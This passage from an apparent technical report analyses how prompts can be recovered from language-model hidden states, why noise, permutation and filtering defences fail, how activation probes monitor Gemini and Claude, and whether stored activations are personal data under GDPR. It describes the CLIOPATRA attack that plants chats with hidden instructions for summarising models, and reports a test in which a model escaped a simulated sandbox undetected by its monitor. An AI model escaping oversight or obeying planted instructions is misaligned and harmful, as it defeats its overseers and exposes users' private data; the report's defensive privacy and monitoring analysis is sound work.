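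Hidden states are harder to protect this way, because the rest of the model has to compute an answer from them. Dong and colleagues tested several defences on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using their T5 decoder for the attack. They measured the model's usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input embeddings, MMLU fell below 40% and the attack worked almost as well as before. Five times as much noise stopped the attack but also lowered the model's MMLU score to the level of guessing.

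They also tried differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a randomised output. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε limits how much seeing the output can change the odds between two prompts. If ε is 0.1, the odds change by at most about 10%, whatever method the attacker uses. Dong and colleagues limited the activations to a range of ±200 and added Laplace noise, whose size is normally the width of the range divided by ε. At ε = 5,000, MMLU scores dropped only mildly, and the decoder worked as well as it did without noise. But an ε of 5,000 lets the odds change by a factor of about 10²¹⁷¹, which gives no practical protection. The ±200 limit also seems to apply to each number separately. If so, the ε for a whole state of 4,096 numbers would be 4,096 times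 as large.

The TBS attack recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest of these noise levels, so testing only TBS would have made noise look like an effective defence.

For some models, adding noise to the activations ruins the output before it stops an attacker from recovering the user's text. Fan and colleagues added noise to the activations of Falcon3-1B and asked GPT-4o to grade the answers from 0 to 4. At their highest noise level, the average grade was 0.53, yet the ActInv attack still recovered tokens with 79% precision. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same noise cut precision to 4%, with an average grade of 0.54. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports results for noise added to every layer on the user's device. Small amounts left the attacker with 65% to 89% accuracy, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised perplexity to between 903 and 4,222. Perplexity is roughly the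 number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so these models had stopped producing usable text.

### Why a little noise does so little

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the whole prompt if the noise eₜ in each state satisfies

‖eₜ‖ < Δₜ / 2

where Δₜ is again the smallest gap between candidate tokens at that position. This sounds like a narrow guarantee, because noise spread over thousands of coordinates adds up to a long vector.

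Suppose the gap Δ is 0.62, the smallest distance between two prompts' last-layer states that Nikolaou and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. This value is only illustrative, because it is not a measured gap between candidate tokens. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2. That is about ten times the limit of Δ/2 = 0.31, so the theorem no longer applies.

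The attacker would still almost always succeed by computing the clean state of every candidate and picking the one closest to the noisy state. "Lithium" loses to "aspirin" only if the noise pushes the state more than halfway towards "aspirin", along the line between the two. Along any one line, the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.05, so it would have to be 0.31 / 0.05 = 6.2 standard deviations from zero in the wrong direction. The chance of that is about 2.8 in ten billion. With 128,000 candidates, all at least 0.62 from the right one,

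P(wrong token) ≤ 128,000 × 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004

This is below 1 in 10,000, and the attacker would recover all eleven tokens of the lithium question at least 99.9% of the time.

An attacker would have to replace SIPIT's fixed tolerance with this closest match, because the right token would be about 3.20 away from the noisy activation and its nearest rival about 3.26. The defender would need six times as much noise for even one rival at this gap to be closer than the right token 16% of the time.

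The same calculation casts doubt on the result for sentence embeddings. Two guesses whose embeddings have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. If one guess is correct, noise of 0.01 per coordinate would make the other look closer less than once in a trillion tries. So the noise probably disrupted Vec2Text's corrector, which was not trained on noisy vectors, but did little to stop an attacker from ranking finished guesses. Search also works on noisy vectors because the noise rarely changes which vectors are closest.

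Noise also averages out if a service adds fresh noise each time it processes the same text. Averaging 100 copies reduces the noise to a tenth.

### Rounding and deleting numbers

Dong and colleagues quantised Llama's weights to 8 and then 4 bits, and the decoder still recovered prompts nearly as well as before. Quantisation would otherwise be a practical defence, because it saves memory and lowered Llama's MMLU score only at 4 bits, and then only slightly.

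They rounded the weights rather than the activations, but rounding activations shouldn't help much either if the attacker has one state per token. Even at one bit per coordinate, a state has 4,096 bits, and identifying a token takes only 17. Since rounding follows a fixed rule, the attacker can round each candidate's state the same way before comparing. Coarse rounding might remove more information from a single state that represents a long text.

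Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and scales up the rest. When Dong and colleagues deleted at least 70% of each state, the model's MMLU score fell almost to the level of random guessing, but the recovered texts still scored more than 70 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. A score in that range means only partial recovery, since in another of their tests on the same kind of messages, a similarity of 72 came with a token F1 of 43.

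### Aiming the perturbation

Random noise is an inefficient defence if most of it lies in directions that don't affect the attacker. Suppose a layer doubles one number and halves another. If noise shifts each output by 0.1, an attacker who works backwards to the inputs will be off by 0.05 on the first number and by 0.2, four times as much, on the second.

Fan and colleagues' Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) measures this effect for each layer. For one of the attention matrices in Qwen3-0.6B, the PAF averaged about 0.9 for noise in random directions and reached 2.4 in the most sensitive direction. The sigmoid functions had low PAFs throughout, so small errors in the activations caused only small errors in the attacker's reconstruction. When Fan and colleagues removed these functions, the model produced only meaningless characters.

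The PriPert defence uses the gradients of the layers on the user's device to decide which activation values to keep, and sets the rest to zero. With half of the values zeroed on Qwen3-30B, ActInv's precision on general questions was 47.8%, compared with 97.4% when the smallest values were zeroed instead. The answers were also more accurate, scoring 2.82 out of 4 instead of 2.00, but still clearly worse than the 3.85 that PriPert scored when it zeroed only a tenth of the values. Medical questions were harder to protect, and ActInv recovered 54.2% at the same setting. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a desktop graphics card, about four times as long as the simpler defences.

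Fan and colleagues also prove that any input that exactly reproduces the altered activation must lie at least a certain distance from the true token's embedding. They conclude that if this minimum distance is more than half the distance from the true token to the closest other token, the attacker can't find the true token by looking up the one nearest to the reconstruction. This doesn't follow, because if the true token is at 0 on a line and the other token is at 1, a reconstruction at −0.6 meets the condition but is still closest to the true token.

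The proof also doesn't cover attackers who run real tokens through the model and compare the results. PriPert leaves the numbers it keeps unchanged, so a state of 4,096 numbers would still contain about 410 exact values after 90% were deleted. An attacker could ignore the zeros and compare only those values. Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv already does this because it uses cosine distance, but that distance depends on the length of the attacker's full vector, including the coordinates that PriPert deleted. They tested PriPert against three other attacks, but not against SIPIT, which would be the obvious one to adapt.

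Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives a clear example of directed noise failing against an informed attacker. The attacker had one noisy hidden state and had to pick the matching prompt from a list. Bell concentrated the noise in directions that separate prompts but matter little to the model's predictions. On Mistral-7B, an attacker using ordinary distance was right 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other kinds of noise that did similar damage to the predictions. Bell then let the attacker use the noise's covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much noise there is in each direction:

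distance² = (h̃ − h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − h)

Here h̃ is the noisy state and h is a candidate's clean state. The formula gives little weight to very noisy directions, and the attacker's success rate rose to 100% at every noise level.

Bell tried 1,536 combinations of noise type and strength across five models and 32 layers. No combination preserved the model's most likely next token at least half the time while also limiting the best attacker to success at most half the time.

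A related proof helps to explain why. If K is the damage to the predictions that the defender accepts, the noise has to share a fixed budget of 2K among d independent directions. At least one direction gets no more than 2K/d. For a difference of size ρ in that direction, the squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore at least

ρ²d / 2K

which grows with the width of the model. The bound applies to all Gaussian noise that covers every direction, but Bell notes that the worst direction may not correspond to any two real prompts. The failure on real prompts is therefore a measurement, and other kinds of alteration could do better.

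Bell also trained small models that make their predictions from only a narrow part of each state, so a defender can add noise to the rest. These models offered a better trade-off, but their perplexity was about five to six times that of an ordinary model of the same size.

### Learned filters

A defender can also train a network to remove the text and keep what a task needs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) do this for sentence embeddings in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*. Their method, Eguard, trains a small transformer to convert each embedding into a new one that shares as little information as possible with the text but still works for chosen tasks. They report that Eguard protects over 95% of tokens and gives the same results as the original embeddings more than 98% of the time on four tasks.

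Their tests include an adaptive attacker who has a copy of the filter and trains a decoder on its output, which is a much better test than using only a decoder trained on the original embeddings. However, the attack they describe writes the text in one pass, while Vec2Text got most of its accuracy from embedding its guesses and revising them. An attacker with the filter could do the same, or confirm a guessed text by passing its embedding through the filter. The 95% figure therefore applies only to the decoders tested, and others might recover more.

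*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* proposes adding small trained adapters to the layers that run on a user's device, and tests defences against a newly trained attacker. In its medical examples, a moderate setting hides conditions and drug names, which are the most sensitive words in the lithium question. A stronger setting garbles nearly everything. Adapters trained this way depend on their developers anticipating what is sensitive and how attackers will try to recover it.

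### Scrambling with a secret

Permutation schemes shuffle the numbers in each state, or the order of the tokens, before a third party runs the model. A state of 4,096 numbers has about 10¹³⁰¹⁹ possible orders, too many for an attacker to find the right one by guessing.

Thomas and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't have to guess the shuffled order. Shuffling only reorders the numbers, so the attacker can sort the stolen state and each candidate's state before comparing them. In the earlier three-word example, the state for "lithium" after "take" was (0.7, 0.4). If a scheme shuffles it to (0.4, 0.7), the attacker sorts the three candidates' states into (0.1, 0.6), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6), and "lithium" still matches. If the scheme shuffles the tokens instead, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining states. With these adaptations, the attack recovered prompts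 almost perfectly and broke three published schemes.

Thomas and colleagues' alternative, Cascade, splits the tokens among several machines so that none receives every state. Someone who controls one machine is missing the states of some tokens, and these gaps greatly increase the computation needed for a token-by-token search. Thomas and colleagues calculated how much computation their own attack on Cascade would need and tested the system against trained decoders, but they don't claim cryptographic security. The protection also disappears if the machines' operators share their states.

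Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to protect the KV cache. It shuffles the tokens within each block and multiplies the block by secret matrices. The service reverses this when it uses the cache, so the model's accuracy barely changes. All three of their attacks failed on the protected cache. Yi and colleagues later attacked KV-Cloak with their list of first-layer value vectors, which works in any token order. KV-Cloak is meant for caches that leak, and can't protect users from an operator who holds the key.

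*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proposes secretly rotating the hidden states and using a transformer designed to work on rotated states. The attacker can no longer just look up the nearest embedding and must first work out the rotation from the model's weights, which the paper describes as substantially harder. But rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if the hidden states for all eleven tokens of the lithium question share one rotation, an attacker with the original model could compare their 11 lengths and 55 pairwise dot products with those of a guessed prompt.

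Covariant obfuscation changes the model together with the data. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), the user replaces each token with another according to a secret permutation of the vocabulary, so "lithium" might become "carpet". The server runs a version of the model with matching changes to its weights. An attacker can exploit any quantity that the scrambling leaves unchanged, as Thomas and colleagues did by sorting, so the designers also add noise to the weights and permute parts of the attention mechanism.

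The scheme, called AloePri, was tested against attacks based on optimisation, trained inversion models and quantities that the scrambling leaves unchanged. One of the theorems about it uses a distance between permutations, so it appears to concern how well the server can identify the secret permutation. Even without identifying the whole permutation, a server that saw many prompts scrambled with it could count how often each token appears, much as people solve newspaper ciphers by counting letters.

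### An attacker who adapts to each defence

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) attacks nine published defences. The attacker applies an approximate copy of the defence to other texts and trains a network to identify the token behind each altered vector. The attacker also trains the network on the stolen vectors, whose text is unknown, to give consistent answers when different parts of a vector are masked.

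How safe a defence looked depended heavily on the attack. TextObfuscator combines noise with mixing similar tokens. In a test on film reviews, the TBS attack recovered only 0.8% of the tokens it protected and a simple lookup recovered none, but Huang and colleagues recovered 91.6%. Against ObfusLM, which shuffles the vocabulary and mixes tokens, they recovered 73.5%, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack in their main comparison. Their result fell to 54.5% when they excluded the target prompts from the network's training. The 73.5% figure is realistic for a server that keeps everything it receives.

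They also tested four of the defences on a task that involved writing emails. Quality here is the overlap in words between the model's text and a reference text, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Defence | Llama-3-8B: quality | Llama-3-8B: tokens recovered | Qwen3.5-27B: quality | Qwen3.5-27B: tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 99.5% | 0.79 | 99.8% |
| DPNR (noise, ε = 15) | 0.70 | 94.4% | 0.05 | 30.1% |
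| Santext (random word substitution, ε = 3) | 0.43 | 68.3% | 0.45 | 69.1% |
| ObfusLM (ε = 1) | 0.40 | 72.3% | 0.44 | 78.8% |
| DP-Forward (noise, ε = 15) | 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.00 | 3.8% |

The attack recovered names, figures and other sensitive tokens about as often as other tokens. DPNR worked so differently on the two models because it doesn't reliably scale its noise to the size of their activations. DP-Forward has a formal privacy guarantee for the whole vector and resisted the attack, but the model's text was worthless.

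Huang and colleagues did not test Eguard or AloePri because neither had open-source code, so the figures for both come from their designers' own tests.

### What the recipient needs

A server that finishes the model's computation needs almost everything in the activations that could affect the answer. For the lithium question, this includes the drug, since a safe answer depends on it. Noise that prevents an attacker from recovering "lithium" therefore also prevents the model from using it to answer.

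A monitor that checks for one property may need far less information from the activations. Huang and colleagues found that some noise defences limited recovery while preserving accuracy on the simple task of judging whether a film review was positive, but the same defences made a model useless at finding names in text. Bell's results also depend on the task, because Bell measures usefulness by whether the model still predicts the same next token, which a monitor doesn't need to do.

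An operator could run a probe on the clean activations and release only a yes-or-no flag. To make the flag differentially private, the operator would report the true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, 73% of the flags would be true. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model's weights and has unlimited computing power. A 27% error rate is too high for decisions about individual users, but the recipient can correct for it when estimating how common a problem is among thousands of them. Ten independently randomised flags about the same message would raise the total ε to 10, so the operator has to limit how many questions each message answers.

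This works only if the recipient can name the property in advance. An investigator searching old activations for a problem nobody had anticipated needs much more of the information in each state, and any noise light enough to allow that search will probably leave much of the prompt recoverable too.

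## What monitoring systems read and what they store

The privacy risk from a monitoring system depends mostly on what it saves and who can access it. A monitor can read every hidden state in a conversation and save only one number, or save enough for someone to reconstruct the whole conversation.

### Why developers want to read activations

Language models now commonly monitor AI agents by reading the agents' actions, written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release.

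One such property is that models need to write out their steps to solve hard problems. AISI gave models maths problems to answer without any written working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take at most about six. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs.

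OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and names activations as another route. In May 2026, AISI listed probes among the techniques developers use. It warned that probes depend on internal representations that people can interpret, and that these may not last either. The sandbox test shows why developers want a source of evidence besides the text, though it doesn't show that a probe would have caught the escapes.

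AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as both tracking agents while they work and working out afterwards what happened in an incident. For tracking, a monitor only needs to read activations as the model computes them. Investigating an incident requires a record, but not necessarily one of activations.

### From hidden states to a score

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The researchers chose probes mainly for their low cost. Having a second model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of the service, while a probe reuses hidden states that the first model already computes. They estimate that probes cost over 10,000 times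 less than a language-model monitor.

Their selected probe reads one hidden state per token, from a layer halfway through the model. A small network processes each state, and ten "heads" then each compute two numbers for the token: a value v, for how suspicious it looks, and a score s, for how much weight it should get. Each head averages over the last ten tokens:

v̄ₜ = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ)

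The probe's result depends on the highest average over any part of the prompt, because a short attack in a prompt of up to a million tokens would barely change the overall average. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3.0%.

The probe can run without a log. To update the averages, it needs two numbers per head for each of the last ten tokens, 200 in total, plus the highest averages so far. It can discard each hidden state immediately after reading it. Kramár and colleagues show that a related probe, which averages over the whole prompt, can also update its result token by token without storing a cache.

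*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic has tested. A linear probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without blocking them. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a large classifier on every exchange.

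### What happens after the score

Google's system combines the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. For scores in between, it asks Flash to read the text. The table shows how often the probe and Flash were wrong when each worked alone:

| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
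|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary short prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed an attack in a long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed an attack rewritten as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their probe outperforms all the language models, but in their main results one of those models, Flash, has the lowest weighted error, at 2.04%. That version of the probe scored 2.50%, and the selected probe scored 2.64%. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is uncertain. The cost advantage is much clearer, since the probe and Flash together made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

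The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. We can't infer from either figure what share of users' prompts a second model would read in practice, because attacks made up more than a third of the test prompts and are far rarer in real traffic.

Because attacks are rare, most people whose prompts get flagged will have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. At the rates in the table, the probe alone would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless prompts, so about 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. A second model can clear most of the harmless ones, but it has to read them first, and the system running it may save a copy.

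Long conversations give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n checks has a false-alarm rate p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a 5% false positive rate per check, which grows to 40% over ten checks. At 0.7% per prompt, a harmless conversation of ten prompts would have a 6.8% chance of being flagged if errors were independent. The true chance is probably lower, because a probe that gets one prompt right is more likely to get the next one right.

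Gao also shows that operators can't judge a monitor by its AUC alone. One test used instructions hidden in a tool's output that were meant to hijack an agent. A probe with an AUC of 0.92, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 successful attacks. Gao had planned for at least 40 and treats the sample as too small. Two other monitors, set to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%, so an operator who relied on the intended rate would have sent about twice as many harmless cases to review as planned.

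A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). A monitor for self-harm might well flag the lithium question because it mentions a psychiatric drug and a risk of overdose. A reviewer would then read the user's diagnosis, even though the user was trying to take the medicine safely.

The reason recorded for a flag may also be wrong. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested probes and guard models meant to check text against written rules. Deleting or replacing the rule left detection accuracy unchanged for all of them. In one example, a guard model flagged a company for keeping data for 400 days, whether or not the model had been given a rule requiring deletion within 90 days. A log entry that a user broke a particular rule may therefore mean only that the conversation looked like a violation of some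 kind.

### How much space activations take

Consider a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each stored in two bytes. For each token, the hidden states take up

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

or about 262 kB. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes 262 MB, while its text takes some 4 kB. At a million such conversations a day, a complete log would grow by 262 TB a day, compared with 4 GB for the text.

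Cost alone will therefore discourage most companies from logging everything, but it does little to discourage selective logging. One layer's activations for the same conversation take 8.2 MB, and a single hidden state takes 8.2 kB, twice as much as the conversation's text.

Kramár and colleagues store activations for developing probes, not for live monitoring. They recommend saving them to disk so that researchers can try new probe designs without rerunning the large model. Their harmless examples include real chat and coding prompts from Google's users, with personally identifying information removed. The training set has 1,206 short harmless prompts, and the test set, drawn partly from user traffic, has 33,132.

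If the company removes names before it runs the model, the activations can't reveal those names, but the file still isn't strongly anonymous. The lithium question contains no name, address or account number, so a filter for such details would probably leave it unchanged, and someone could still recover the diagnosis from the activations.

Kramár and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers recompute activations during training instead of storing them. They attribute this difference from Google's approach to the number of layers the probes read. Anthropic's probes read several layers, which multiplies the storage needed, while Google's read only one. Recomputing activations therefore already works as an alternative to storing them, at least for training.

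### Log or recompute

For later investigations, an operator could keep only the probe's scores, keep one layer of activations for flagged conversations, or keep text and recompute the activations when needed. The table compares these options for a million conversations of 1,000 tokens, 0.05% of which (500) get flagged:

| What the operator keeps | Space | What it can investigate later | What a thief could learn |
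|---|---|---|---|
| One score per conversation | 4 MB | Only the property that the probe measured | Who scored high |
| One layer for flagged conversations | 4.1 GB | New questions about 500 conversations, using that layer | Probably the text of all 500, if the thief has the weights |
| Text of flagged conversations | 2 MB | New questions about 500 conversations, using any layer | The text of all 500 |
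| Text of every conversation | 4 GB | New questions about any conversation | The text of all one million |

Scores reveal the least, but they are still sensitive if they measure something like suicidal intent. Rounding them would make it much harder to confirm a guessed prompt, with little downside for the operator.

Storing one layer of activations is a poor compromise. Anyone with the model's weights could probably recover the text from it using Thomas and colleagues' attack, it takes up about 2,000 times as much space as the text, and the operator can't use it to study earlier layers directly. It offers some protection against a thief who doesn't have the weights, but encrypting the text would offer more.

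Recomputing activations should work in principle because they are a fixed function of the model's weights and its full input. Gao uses this to prove that activations contain no information about a model's behaviour beyond what is in a complete record of the input, although a probe may extract that information more easily from the activations.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, 2026) tested how closely the record has to match the original. They trained monitors to detect whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer, or whether an instruction hidden in a tool's output had made the model accept a code change. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that let the model answer a yes-or-no question about the conversation it had just processed.

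When the researchers replayed exactly the same tokens, the monitors performed almost identically to monitors that used the live KV cache. They then changed the conversations in various ways and trained new monitors on each version:

| Version of the conversation | AUC across four models |
|---|---|
| Original tokens, replayed | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same text with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
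| Paraphrased prompt | 0.87–0.91 |

The original version beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. Paraphrasing caused a much larger loss, which matters for operators who want to edit personal details out of conversations before saving them. Removing a few names would probably cause a smaller loss, because it changes far less of the prompt than rewording all of it, but the experiment didn't test this.

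A single saved number can also be useful. A baseline that used only the difference between the model's logits for its two possible answers reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96. An operator who knows in advance what to measure may therefore not need to keep the activations or the text. However, this number suited a task with only two possible answers, and it might be useless for investigating something else.

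These results support keeping exact text over activations, at least for the 12- to 32-billion-parameter models Oldfield and colleagues tested. The models gave one-token answers with written reasoning turned off, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that work for hours. The operator would also have to keep the service's instructions, all tool outputs and the exact version of the model. If the operator plans to delete an old model's weights, it would first need to save any activations it still wants.

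The need to capture reasoning that a model doesn't write down is also a weak argument for logging activations. The model does this reasoning while it processes the tokens, so running the same weights on the same tokens should reproduce it, apart from small rounding differences. AISI's findings give developers a good reason to read activations, but an operator that still has the text and the weights has little reason to store them.

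### What retention terms need to cover

Kramár and colleagues explain how Google's probes work but not what the production system keeps after a flag. OpenAI and Anthropic publish limits on storing one kind of internal state, the KV caches they reuse to answer faster.

A time limit on prompt caches doesn't by itself cover a monitor's records. A company could delete the cache on time and still have a probe score, a hidden state saved after a flag, or an activation file made to train the next probe. Similarly, if a "zero retention" offer covered only prompts and answers, the company could delete both and still hold activations that someone could use to recover them.

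To rule this out, the terms would have to name activations and derived scores, give a deletion date for each, and state whether a flag suspends deletion. They would also have to cover backups and copies held by outside vendors. The exception for flagged conversations is especially important because the false-alarm rates suggest it could apply mostly to harmless users.

### When summaries leak

Some companies study conversations through summaries, so that analysts don't have to read individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, does this in four steps:

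1. A language model describes the user's request in each chat and leaves out identifying details.
2. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the system groups similar ones. It discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 chats.
3. A larger model summarises a sample of descriptions from each group.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy, and the system removes those with low grades.

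Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed how an outsider could get around all four. Suppose an attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out the user's disease. The attacker writes a chat with the same details, so that the system will probably group it with the user's chat. The attacker's chat also contains hidden instructions for the first model to preserve its wording and for the summarising model to reveal the medical details in the user's chat.

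If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The system discards these copies on their own, but if the user's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and the system publishes a summary that may name the disease. The minimum size was meant to hide each user among others, but the target is the only real user in this group.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on a local copy of Clio, with invented medical chats mixed into real conversations from a public dataset. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and what it extracted was correct nearly 100% of the time. With 100,000 chats in the system, it was just as precise but worked on fewer of the target chats. The attacker had a list of possible diseases, which made the correct one easier to find in the summary.

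Anthropic acknowledged the risk of this kind of attack but questioned how feasible it was in practice, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it announced a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system, and published summaries from it. A third-party audit didn't reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider that a researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant chats before a study. Their attack therefore hasn't been tested on the live system, where an attacker might have to insert far more chats, potentially millions.

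Clio's summaries give users some protection because they combine many conversations. A monitoring log that replaced each flagged conversation with a written description would lack this protection, because each description would be about one user. Differential privacy would protect published statistics better. Annamalai and colleagues point to URANIA, which offers formal guarantees for summaries of chatbot use, whereas Clio relies on its models following their instructions.

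## Stored activations under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so a company doesn't have to delete anonymous data on request.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how to tell anonymous data from personal data in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The draft's examples include customer records, street cameras and device fingerprints, so applying the guidelines to activations takes some interpretation.

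### The legal test

The first part of the GDPR's two-part test for personal data is whether the information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The EDPB adds that information can relate to someone even if revealing the link requires further processing. An activation can therefore fall under the GDPR even if nobody can read it by eye.

The person must also be identifiable, which means that someone could distinguish them from others in a given context, even without knowing their name, and so treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Thousands of people could have typed the lithium question, but if the same message also mentioned teaching chemistry at a village's only school, it might identify one person.

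The law considers only the means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. Data can therefore be anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because identification would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or because the law effectively prohibits it. At the speed of Thomas and colleagues' attack, recovering the lithium question would take about 26 seconds, and a 1,000-token conversation about 40 minutes. Neither time seems disproportionate for someone who has the weights and one state per token.

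Whether stored activations count as personal data can change over time. The EDPB says that anonymous data becomes personal again if better techniques make identification realistic. A company that had good reason to consider its activation logs anonymous in 2022 may have to reassess them now.

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key separately. If a developer labels a hidden state "user 4821" and has a list linking that number to an account, the state is personal data in the developer's hands, even if nobody could recover a word from it. Inversion matters most once the developer has deleted the list and says the remaining vectors are anonymous.

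### The prompt in another form

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". They argue that a company that stores or transmits these states should have the same data protection duties for them as for the prompt, because SIPIT can recover the prompt's text from them.

This argument is convincing when a developer has the weights and keeps a state for every token, but less convincing when only a single state from a long prompt is available. The recovery experiments support it better than the injectivity proof does, because the legal test depends on which means are practical.

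Stored activations may carry no duties under data protection law if the original text carries none. For example, a request for a pancake recipe that isn't linked to an account is unlikely to be personal data as text, and converting it into vectors doesn't change that.

### Earlier guidance on model weights

In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues quote a statement from the commissioner's paper that it "remains doubtful whether any extractable data records constitute personal data". They point out that this analysis concerns training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

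The EDPB took a stricter view of models in its Opinion 28/2024, published that December. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

Neither the Hamburg paper nor the EDPB opinion settles whether stored activations are personal data. Training blends millions of texts into one set of weights, and tests for whether a particular text was in the training data often do little better than guessing on large models. A hidden state, however, comes from a single prompt, and token-by-token searches can recover such prompts almost perfectly. The Hamburg argument that weights are too abstract to contain personal data therefore fits activations poorly. The EDPB's approach applies more easily because it depends on what someone could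 extract. By that standard, most logs that store one state per token would not be anonymous for anyone who has the model's weights.

### The same file in different hands

The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

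According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the ruling means that whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, calls this a relative approach. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their data, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB.

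A developer that plans to share activations with an auditor would therefore have to tell its users, even if the auditor couldn't identify any of them. For other duties, the holder's own position matters more:

| Who holds the activations | Can they recover the text? | Can they link it to a person? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with account records | Yes | Yes | Personal data |
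| Vendor working on the developer's instructions | Perhaps | Perhaps not | Personal data |
| Independent auditor with the weights | Yes | If the text gives enough clues | Personal data for most real conversations |
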